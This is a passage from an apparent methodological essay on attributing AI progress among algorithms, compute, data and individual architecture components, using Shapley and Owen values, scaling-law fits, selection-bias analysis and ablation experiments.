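The +2 interaction between A and O now requires three contributors, so the rule divides it three ways, and A's share of it falls from 1 to 0.67. D's credit stays the same because D does not interact with O. Leave-one-out still gives A three doublings, but it now also gives three to each half of O, and the credits add up to 10.

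Splitting a contributor has this effect when its parts only work together. If instead each half of O saved half a doubling alone and had its own interaction of +1 with A, A's credit would stay at 2.5. The components of a modern architecture often work only together, so an analyst who lists "the transformer" as one item may get a different result from one who lists attention, normalization and the rest separately.

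The way contributors are grouped can greatly change their shares. *Inequality decomposition values* (Chantreuil and Trannoy, 2013) attributes the income inequality among three people to their sources of income. For the same incomes, wages account for about 45% of the inequality if capital income and social allowances form a single category, and about 24% if they are separate.

An earlier paper by Shorrocks made independence from the list one of six requirements for a good decomposition of inequality. Only one method satisfies all six, and it gives the same percentage shares whichever measure of inequality the analyst chooses. Chantreuil and Trannoy think this is too great a drawback, because some measures give more weight to transfers among the rich and others to transfers among the poor. They prefer to keep marginal contribution and accept a weaker kind of independence.

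They get this from the Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. It sorts the contributors into groups, divides the total among the groups by the Shapley rule, and then divides each group's credit among its members. This is the same as averaging only over orders that keep each group's members together. With the two halves of O in one group, 12 of the 24 possible orders remain. A's credit returns to 2.5, D's is 1.5, and each half of O gets 1.

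In another of Chantreuil and Trannoy's examples, people receive labour income, capital income and two kinds of welfare benefit. Labour income's Owen value is −0.043 points of inequality whether the two benefits are separate or merged. It is negative because labour income offsets some of the inequality in benefits. On the same data, merging the benefits changes labour income's Shapley value from −0.057 to −0.014. Splitting capital income could still change labour income's Owen value, because the two belong to the same group. Negative values make percentages hard to interpret, as Audoly and colleagues warn, so it is safer to report the values in their original unit.

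The analyst also has to choose the groups for the Owen value. The new way of rescaling signals happens inside the network, so it could reasonably count as architecture. If it is grouped with A and the higher learning rate is left on its own, A's credit falls to 2 and the rescaling gets 1, which gives the architecture group 3 of the 6 doublings, compared with 2.5 under the first grouping. Groups are easiest to defend when the analyst fixes them before seeing the results and chooses them to match the question, for example by grouping changes that a developer would have to adopt together.

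### Combinations that never existed

If the developer adopted D, then A, then O, only four of the eight combinations existed: the old method, D alone, D with A, and all three. The Shapley value also uses the savings from the other four: A alone, O alone, A with O, and D with O. Critics object that credit for real progress should not depend on models that nobody built. Using Shapley values to explain machine-learning predictions raises a similar objection. For instance, to see how a credit-scoring model would behave without an applicant's age, an analyst may substitute other people's ages and end up testing the model on unrealistic applicants, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage.

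Part of the reply is that any claim about what a change contributed compares the actual result with some alternative. Under leave-one-out, A's credit depends on the result for D and O without A, which this developer never built. Only historical order avoids unbuilt combinations, but the credit it assigns depends on the order in which the changes happened to occur.

Researchers can also build many of the missing combinations, for example by training an old architecture on modern data or a new one with an old optimizer. A poor result is still a valid measurement. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gave a miniature image transformer no more compute than a 1989 network had used and found that it performed badly. A Shapley calculation that included this combination would correctly give the transformer less credit for progress at that scale.

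However, the number of combinations to test doubles with each added change. Three changes have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping contributors to keep the number down. The alternative is to use a statistical model to predict the missing results, but the credits then depend on how well the model extrapolates. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that their model predicts an accuracy even for a training set far too large for the available compute to process, and they call that prediction meaningless.

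"Without A" can also have more than one meaning. Chantreuil and Trannoy consider removing an income source either by deleting the income or by sharing it equally among everyone. In their three-person example, inequality from wages alone is 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the other income is deleted, but 0.04 if it is shared equally. A language model has to have some architecture and some data, so removing either one always means replacing it with something older, and the analyst has to specify the replacement.

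The objection is strongest for combinations that could not work at all. Suppose O is a procedure for adjusting a component that exists only in the new architecture, so O without A is meaningless. One solution is to assume that O has no effect without A, which gives a saving of 0 for O alone and 2 for D with O. Another is to average only over the three orders in which A comes before O.

| Treatment of O without A | A | D | O |
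|---|---|---|---|
| Works as in the original table | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Saves nothing | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Excluded, so A always comes before O | 1.67 | 1.33 | 3 |

Both solutions are reasonable and use the same measurements of every combination that can exist, but O gets twice as much credit under one as under the other. If the analyst assumes that O saves nothing without A, O and A split their interaction equally. If the analyst requires A to come first, O gets all of it, as it would under historical order. The defence of the Shapley value therefore works well for combinations that researchers could have trained but did not. For combinations they could never have trained, the analyst has to choose a convention, and in this example that choice changes O's credit by 1.5 of the 6 doublings.

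## Dividing progress with a statistical model of past systems

A Shapley calculation requires performance figures for combinations that nobody has built, such as 2012 methods with a 2018 budget. Training all of them would be expensive, and few organisations could afford it for the largest systems. Some researchers have instead collected published results, fitted a scaling law with the date as one of its inputs, and used it to predict how the missing combinations would perform.

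An ordinary scaling law has no date in it. It predicts the same loss for a 2012 model and a 2022 model if they have the same number of parameters and training tokens. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues multiply each model's parameters N and tokens D by a factor that grows with the publication date:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y is the date in years, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are constant rates of improvement. If b is 0.5, a million tokens have the same effect as 1.65 million would have had a year earlier. These effective quantities then replace N and D in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

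L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

The tokens needed for a given result halve every ln(2)/b years, and the parameters needed halve every ln(2)/a years. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add. If parameters and tokens each halve every 16.8 months, compute halves every 8.4 months.

The fitted equation predicts the loss for any combination of model size, amount of data and date. To divide the progress made from one real system to a later one, the analyst changes the inputs one at a time from the older system's values to the newer one's and records how much each change lowers the predicted loss. The analyst then averages each input's effect over all possible orders of the changes.

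### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu were the first to use this approach in machine learning. They extended an existing dataset of 124 ImageNet classifiers, took at most three models from any one paper, and left out later re-implementations, which might have benefited from newer software. Their equation treats accuracy P as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data. With their estimates filled in and the noise term left out, it is:

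P = σ(u)·σ(v)

u = 0.889 + 0.159·(Year − 2012) + 0.154·ln(compute)

v = 1.783 + 0.019·(Year − 2012) + 0.063·ln(data)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1. Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Because the two curves are multiplied together, a shortage of images limits accuracy no matter how much compute is available.

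Take an imaginary 2016 classifier that learned from the same images as AlexNet but used ten times the compute. The equation predicts these accuracies:

| | AlexNet's compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 methods | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| 2016 methods | 71.1% | 75.1% |

Newer methods add about 10 percentage points if they come before the extra compute and about 9 if they come after it. Their Shapley value is 9.5 of the 14.4 points, or 66%, and compute gets the other 34%. Only two of these four systems have counterparts in the example's history, so the accuracies of the other two come entirely from the equation.

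Erdil and Besiroglu did the same calculation for eleven pairs of real classifiers, including these four:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | No change |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | No change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

They attribute 25% to 70% of the progress to algorithms, 30% to 55% to compute and, where the training set grew, 10% to 30% to data.

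The algorithmic share is lower for later pairs, but this doesn't show that algorithmic progress slowed. The equation assumes the same rate of improvement every year, so the credit for algorithms depends mainly on the time between the two systems. The algorithmic share falls when the newer system also used much more compute or data. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models, especially from the early years, to estimate a rate for each year, and they warn against concluding that the real pace was constant.

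They also divided the algorithmic share, giving improvements that make better use of compute between four and eleven times as much credit as improvements that make better use of data. The yearly coefficient for data, 0.019, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data coefficients are also the hardest to estimate. Without added assumptions to keep them within a reasonable range, about 5% of resampled datasets gave unrealistic values.

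### Language models

Ho and colleagues applied the approach to text. They gathered more than 400 language models, of which 231 had the perplexity score, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the equation needs. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting each version to all the models but one, predicting the performance of the one left out, and repeating this for every model.

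Their preferred version fits separate values of A and B for each benchmark but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. It sets the floor E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in results not used to fit it. Versions in which the exponents change over time did nearly as well, at 88% to 91%. The data are therefore weak evidence on whether better methods shifted the scaling curve by a constant factor or made it steeper, and the preferred version assumes a constant factor.

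The preferred version of the model gives a halving time of 8.4 months, and the ten best versions together give 7.8 months. The preprint's 95% interval was about 5 to 14 months, but the paper Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data. The published range is equivalent to an annual gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Over the 9.6 years behind the 22,000-fold headline figure, the slow end implies a total gain of about 40-fold, and the fast end implies an implausible gain of about 2 × 10^17-fold.

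For the Shapley calculation, Ho and colleagues divided the fall in predicted perplexity among four contributors. "Efficiency" in their table means the effect of the date:

| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
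| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Between 2012 and 2016, efficiency accounts for 41% of the improvement. From the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer, it accounts for 21%, and more parameters account for the rest. From that transformer to GPT-2, it accounts for only 5%, because little time passed and both the model and its training set grew greatly.

Ho and colleagues conclude in their summary that scaling supplied 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms 5% to 40%. Those ranges show how the split varies across pairs like these and are not confidence intervals around one answer. The table gives no margins of error, although every entry depends on rates of progress that the data only loosely determine.

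The unit used to measure progress affects the shares here too. From the 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, efficiency is credited with 19% of the fall in perplexity. Dividing the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, as in the 22 billion-fold calculation, gives algorithms 42%. The two calculations cover somewhat different periods and use different estimates of how much scale increased, so the unit may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader could cite the same paper to say that algorithms contributed either a fifth or two fifths of progress.

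### What the year stands for

The 21% in the LSTM-to-transformer row is the credit for two years of average progress across the field, not the transformer's share of the improvement. The preferred equation has no input for architecture, so it would have predicted the same result for an LSTM published in 2018 with the same number of parameters and the same training set. It also spreads the effect of any sudden breakthrough over the whole period. Ho and colleagues had to add a separate term to estimate the transformer's own gain.

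Ho and colleagues also fitted the equation without transformers to see how fast other methods had improved. The central estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the estimate was no longer statistically significant. A test for changes in the pace of progress was only slightly more informative. Progress appeared much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but using other years as the dividing point showed only small differences. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up.

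The year variable also captures any other changes over time that the equation leaves out, including changes in the quality of the training text. Researchers may also have adopted more favourable ways of calculating perplexity, although Ho and colleagues think the improvement is too large for this to explain.

Most of the efficiency credit in their table falls under data, but "data efficiency" here means only that later models needed fewer tokens. That could be because the tokens were better or because the models learned more from each one, so the table doesn't show that better text was the main cause. The split between data and parameters is also unstable. In Epoch AI's 2026 essay, Anson Ho writes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the credit to parameters. The estimate for compute as a whole was much more stable.

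The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate because budgets grew as methods improved. Suppose the logarithm of reducible loss falls by 0.20 a year while training compute triples every year. If the scaling exponent is 0.10, compute accounts for 0.11 of the fall and methods for 0.09, equivalent to a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency each year. If the exponent is 0.05, compute accounts for only 0.055 and methods for 0.145, equivalent to an 18-fold gain. Both exponents fit the trend equally well, so determining which is right requires models that depart from it, such as a small model from a late year.

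### Selection bias

The developers of those unusual models had reasons for choosing their size. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the equation gives every developer the same quality of methods at a given date, but some are ahead of others. A developer can often tell from small experiments how good its methods are before deciding how large a model to train. If size and quality are related among models from the same year, the fit will attribute part of the effect of one to the other.

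Whitfill concentrates on training data and simplifies the law to a single term. In logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y0) − β·ε

The term ε measures how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that date. Analysts can't observe ε, so they leave it out of the regression. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β, the yearly fall in loss at a fixed amount of data divided by the effect of adding data.

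If developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods, perhaps because both require strong engineering teams, then ε and D rise together. The regression attributes the whole advantage to the larger datasets, so it overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. Conversely, a developer with better methods may release the leading model with less data than its rivals. Large datasets then appear to help less than they do, so the regression underestimates β and overestimates algorithmic progress.

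Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression gave a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on how much developers differ within a year, which Whitfill had to assume. The simulations show that the bias could be large, but not which way it runs in the real data.

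Controlled experiments, which hold the method fixed while changing the amount of data, hint at the direction of the selection bias. They put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, dividing by the larger β would make estimated progress about nine times slower, which Whitfill offers as a first-pass estimate.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two exponents measure different things. The scaling law fitted to the experiments has a floor, while Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has none. Consider a model with a loss of 2.5, of which 0.3 comes from having too little data. With an exponent of 0.37, doubling the data reduces that part to about 0.23 and the total loss to 2.43. In a law without a floor, an exponent of 0.04 would give the same fall. Leaving out the floor would also shrink the yearly coefficient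 by about the same proportion, so the rate of progress, β_year/β, would hardly change. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that including a floor made no practical difference to their halving times. The ninefold gap between the exponents could therefore arise without any selection bias.

The general objection still holds, and Ho accepts it. In Epoch AI's essay he calls the assumption of equal quality across developers "clearly false" and the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He adds that a coding error Whitfill found in the original study made little difference to the numbers. Ho still thinks that required compute falls several-fold each year, because several ways of estimating it agree. For example, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used similar training compute but scored much better on a test of general knowledge, and estimates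 an annual gain of 2-fold to 5-fold from the difference.

That comparison holds compute roughly constant, so it avoids much of the problem of separating compute from time. It still requires an estimate of how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed, and it counts better data as part of the gain. The methods agree, but they could share the same bias, because most of the other estimates also rely on models whose developers chose how much compute to use. Whitfill suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or finding an outside event that changed developers' compute but not the quality of their methods.

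The same bias carries over to the Shapley shares. When β is too low, the equation underestimates how much a larger training set would have helped an old system, so scale gets too little credit and the year gets too much. When β is too high, the error is reversed. Averaging over every order of the inputs doesn't correct this, because every order uses the same fitted exponents.

### Shares of variance

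A Shapley calculation can also divide the differences among a collection of models rather than the progress from one model to another. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* does both with the same data, so the results are easy to compare. Its 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025, and its measure of performance is the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. The regression is:

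log-odds = constant + 0.79·log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect, which represents progress shared across the industry, raises the log-odds by 0.69 between the earliest and latest periods. Raising 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79 gives a compute-equivalent gain of 7.5.

R² is the proportion of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for. To divide it among the explanatory factors, the analyst fits the regression with every subset of them and averages how much R² rises when each factor is added. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, and 47% remains unexplained. Shared progress accounts for 3% to 10%, depending on which models the sample includes.

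It would be a mistake to conclude that shared progress produced at most a tenth of the improvement. The paper also compares two leading models from the beginning and end of the period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5:

| Contributor | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Factors specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

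The entries add up to the total apart from rounding. Shared progress accounts for 28% of the net improvement here, several times its share of the variance. Compute accounts for more than 100% of the net improvement because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

A factor's share of variance depends on how widely it varies within the sample, while its share of progress depends on how much it changed between two dates. If every model in a sample came out in the same month, the progress they shared would explain none of the variation among them, even if they were all far better than models from the year before.

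The choice of sample can also change the answer, even if the technology is the same. Suppose half the models come from a later period, which alone raises their scores by 0.7 in log-odds. This adds about 0.12 to the variance. If the models' training compute has a standard deviation of one factor of ten, compute adds about 0.62, five times as much. If the sample also included enough very small and very large models to double that standard deviation, compute would add 2.5, twenty times as much as the period, although a later model would still score 0.7 higher than an earlier one with the same compute. In the real data, restricting the sample to major developers raises compute's share of the variance from 32% to 45%.

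Shares of variance are useful for measuring how well a model's compute, date and developer predict its score. The large unexplained share shows that models differ greatly even after accounting for all three. But these shares describe differences among models, and they have no fixed relation to how the field improved.

### OpenAI's loss record

All of these studies had to combine results from many developers. In November 2026, Pachocki published more consistent data on 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, with every model's loss measured on the same text from the company's codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

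Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The change is striking because, under a power law, the decline should slow. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the absolute drop gets smaller.

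Part of the change may be due to how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but acknowledges that there is little test text.

If the break is real, it could still have several causes. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and released the accumulated research in one model, known as Spud, around March 2026. In this account, larger training runs followed, using compute that had been available but underused. The research itself may never have accelerated, since two years of ordinary progress released all at once would look like a sudden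 jump on a chart of release dates. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. The timing fits, but gw infers much of the story from public remarks and typical training times, and does not claim to have established it.

A series of losses and dates isn't enough to divide progress this way, because the equation of Ho and colleagues also requires each model's parameters and training tokens. If the loss falls from 0.85 to 0.77 and the scaling exponent is 0.093, as in Gundlach and colleagues' fit, the improvement is equivalent to about 16 times as much compute with a loss floor of 0.5, but only about 5 times as much with a floor of 0.3. Even if the correct figure were known to be 16, the improvement could come from a training run 16 times as large with the old methods, a run of the same size with methods 16 times as efficient, or a fourfold increase in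 both. Better methods could mean a better model recipe or better data. Since the test text is code, adding more or cleaner code to the training data could lower this loss by more than it improved the model overall.

The record also leaves out whatever happens after pretraining, which Kaplan notes is true of loss in general. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Dividing up the fall in pretraining loss would leave that progress unattributed.

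## Measuring contributions by removing components

Controlled experiments avoid the selection bias in published results, because the researcher decides which model gets which method. In the simplest kind, an ablation, the researcher trains a complete model, removes one component or replaces it with an older one, trains again, and measures how much more compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss.

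A component's measured contribution depends on the design of the experiment. Removing it from a modern model gives its leave-one-out credit, while adding it to an old model gives its first-in credit. Changing several components together gives their joint gain but not how to divide it among them. A new component may also need different training settings, especially a different learning rate, so the researcher has to decide how much to retune after each change. The researcher must also compare the versions at a loss they can all reach, which can be no lower than the lowest loss the worst version reaches.

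Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. They trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the 6ND rule. They tried three learning rates for each version, and more if the default was not the best. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so the models were very weak.

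| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each sub-layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other schedules | Under 1.05 |

Normalization rescales the signals inside the network, and RMSNorm does this more simply than LayerNorm. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every parameter, whereas AdamW adapts the step size for each. Position encodings supply token order, which attention would otherwise ignore. An activation function is the non-linear step within a layer.

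This method does not work well for some innovations. Loss per token is not comparable across tokenizers, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are hard to train well at small sizes. Gundlach and colleagues relied on other researchers' results for these innovations. They put the gain from mixture of experts at no more than a factor of 2 and left tokenizers out of their total.

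### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the separate gains multiply by building a "Retro" transformer similar to the 2017 original. It has the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule, but keeps AdamW. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. For the whole move from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

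The second comparison adds little evidence of interaction. The product is about 2.7 times too high in both comparisons because the 21.7 figure includes the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer as a single measured gain, so the shortfall comes from the same four components each time.

Replacing one modern component with its older version can overstate that component's contribution, because the older version may not suit the rest of the system. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Judging engines by this swap would overestimate the contribution of better engines. Consistent with this, reverting normalization alone roughly doubled the compute required, but reverting it together with three other components raised the requirement by only a third.

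The analogy implies that the components work better together, so the leave-one-out credits count the gain from combining them more than once. The term "sub-multiplicative" might suggest that the components do the same job, but if they did, the separate gains would multiply to less than the joint gain.

The size of the interaction depends on whether the gains are estimated from scaling laws or individual training curves, a choice that Gundlach and colleagues explain in a footnote. The 1.33 and the 7.9 come from scaling laws fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training curves give the modern transformer a gain of 2.7 over the Retro transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the four components together achieve 23% of the predicted gain with the fitted laws but 78% with the training curves.

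Gundlach and colleagues chose the fitted laws for consistency with their other scaling results, but the training curves seem better for this test. Like the separate gains, the training curves come from individual models, so using them compares like with like. The fitted laws use only results from 10^16 FLOP upward, whereas the modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, so the 1.33 figure relies on extrapolating below the fitted range. Some interaction probably exists, but it may be much weaker than the headline comparison suggests.

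Differences in starting values can also create apparent interactions. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a comparison of two architectures built with the same random seed. The two models drew random numbers in a different order, so 53 of their 140 shared parameter blocks started with different values. Copying the starting values from one model to the other changed the estimated interaction between architecture and data from −0.69 to +0.07, which was indistinguishable from zero.

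### The proportional correction

Because the separate gains together exceed the joint gain, Gundlach and colleagues shrink them by multiplying each gain's logarithm by the same factor, which is 0.225 for a joint gain of 1.33. The table applies this correction to both measurements of the joint gain. It combines the type and placement of normalization, and its figure for the schedule's gain is inferred from the total of 3.55.

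| Component | Separate gain | Log share | Corrected to 1.33 | Corrected to 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 2.04 | 56% | 1.17 | 1.75 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.44 | 29% | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| SwiGLU | 1.17 | 12% | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Schedule | 1.03 | 3% | 1.01 | 1.03 |

This is the leave-one-out rule with its credits rescaled to add up. It assumes that the shares stay the same, but the experiment doesn't show that all four gains should shrink alike. For instance, if the only mismatch were between normalization and position encoding, SwiGLU should be credited with its full 1.17.

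The Shapley value accounts for interactions between components, but calculating it for four components requires results for all 16 combinations, and the experiments cover at most six. Treating rotary encoding, SwiGLU and the schedule as one component reduces the number of combinations to four, and only the Retro transformer with modern normalization is missing. Normalization's Shapley value is the geometric mean of its gain in the modern transformer, 2.04, and its gain in the Retro transformer, which is unknown.

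| Normalization's gain in the Retro transformer | Shapley share if the joint gain is 1.33 | Shapley share if the joint gain is 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 56% | 16% |
| 1 (no effect) | 125% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 196% | 56% |
| 2.04 | 250% | 72% |

With a joint gain of 1.33, the Shapley value matches the proportional correction's 56% only if modern normalization made the Retro transformer need almost 50% more compute. That is possible, since a modern component may work badly in an older design. But if normalization had no effect there or helped, it would get credit for more than the whole gain, and the other three components would get negative credit. With a joint gain of 2.7, the two rules agree if normalization cut the Retro transformer's compute needs by a factor of 1.5, which is much more plausible. The proportional correction is therefore a reasonable placeholder for the training-curve result,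 but a doubtful one for the figure Gundlach and colleagues apply it to.

### Adding components to an older model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added components to a basic version of GPT-2 rather than removing them. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured the gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps the altered model took to match the basic model's final loss. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that they picked methods that recurred across families of models, so their results probably overstate the gain from a typical published idea.

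| Addition | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Product of these three | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The methods in the last two rows reduce the resources that attention uses. Both made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger model's efficiency almost unchanged.

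The joint gain from the three helpful components is slightly less than the product of their individual gains. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the components cooperate, but this result shows no sign of cooperation on a multiplicative scale. It looks very different from Gundlach and colleagues' 3.55 and 1.33, although the two teams tested different components and moved in opposite directions.

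Converting the removal results into gains from adding components makes the comparison fairer. If components interact only in pairs, the product of the gains from adding each one to the old model equals the square of the joint gain divided by the product of the gains measured by removing each one. For the Retro transformer this gives 1.33²/3.55, or 0.5, which would mean that adding the modern components singly was harmful on balance. A joint gain of 2.7 instead of 1.33 gives about 2. Sanderson and colleagues saw clear benefits from adding components singly, so their results are easier to reconcile with the training curves.

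The two teams also disagree about individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a 1.44-fold gain from rotary encoding and expect it to depend on the length of the training sequences. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 7- to 11-fold gain from mixture of experts, while Gundlach and colleagues put the limit at 2. The 11 comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways. Sanderson and colleagues also estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the transformer, based on published translation results rather than their own experiment. In one of those results, the transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German system with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 7.7 × 10^19 for the earlier system.

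The results for the larger model should be treated with caution. With sparse attention, it reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the basic model, yet its reported gain is below 1. By the stated definition, a model that beats the basic model's final loss within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1. Training also stopped after 50,000 steps for both sizes, although the full-size model takes about 600,000 to converge. The smaller gains at 110 million parameters could therefore reflect incomplete training as well as size.

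### The smallest complete design

Two contributors need only four combinations, and Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested all four for a different kind of software. SAT solvers determine whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The average numbers solved were:

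| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers add 41 problems on the old computer and 111 on the new one. Better algorithms therefore account for 30% or 80% of the total improvement of 138 problems, depending on whether the solvers or the computer are upgraded first. Their Shapley value is 76 problems, or 55%, and hardware gets the other 45%. Half of the improvement is an interaction that appears only when both the solver and the computer are new.

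The division of credit depends on which solvers represent old and new, even when every combination of solver and computer is tested. Algorithms get 63% of the credit with Grasp as the old solver and Glucose as the new one, but 45% with siege and MapleSat19. If a problem counts as solved when any solver in the group solves it, the old solvers on the old computer solve 87 problems. Upgrading either the solvers or the computer raises this to 124, so algorithms and hardware get equal credit. Upgrading both raises it to 198 out of 200, which may understate what the new solvers and new computer could do together because so few problems are left to solve.

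MapleSat19 won a 2019 competition but did worse than the other new solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware was partly responsible. They do not plan to repeat the contest as an open challenge because developers might optimize new solvers for old machines, which would distort the comparison.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses the Shapley value to divide credit among many SAT solvers. The solvers form a portfolio from which a user picks the best one for each problem, so analysts can calculate the value of any combination from the solvers' separate results. But the components of a language model all change the same network, so each combination needs its own training run.

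### Designs for more components

Testing every combination of n components requires 2^n runs, before any retuning or repetition. With ten components, trying three learning rates and two random seeds for each combination would take 6,144 runs. Putting the ten components into four groups reduces the number of combinations to 16, but doesn't divide the credit among the components within each group.

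Another remedy is to sample orders at random. Each order of ten components passes through nine combinations between the old model and the new one, so 20 orders need at most 182 combinations, including the old and new models. A component's average marginal contribution across these orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) gives an unbiased method that evaluates the smallest and largest combinations exactly and samples the rest.

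Testing components along a single path requires fewer tests but is much less informative. *Fourier Transformers for Latent Crystallographic Diffusion and Generative Modeling* (2026) describes adding five components one by one and then removing them, instead of testing all 32 combinations. This covers at most two of the 120 possible orders.

Fractional designs test a systematically chosen subset of the possible combinations. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a transformer with 51 million parameters by training every combination with an odd number of changes, 16 of the 32 possible, and repeating each with a second seed. Each change is present in eight of these combinations and absent from the other eight, and every other change appears equally often in both groups. The difference in average loss between the two groups measures the effect of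 that change.

| Change | Average reduction in loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 0.098 | 48% |
| Muon optimizer | 0.051 | 25% |
| Recurrent layers in place of most attention | 0.037 | 18% |
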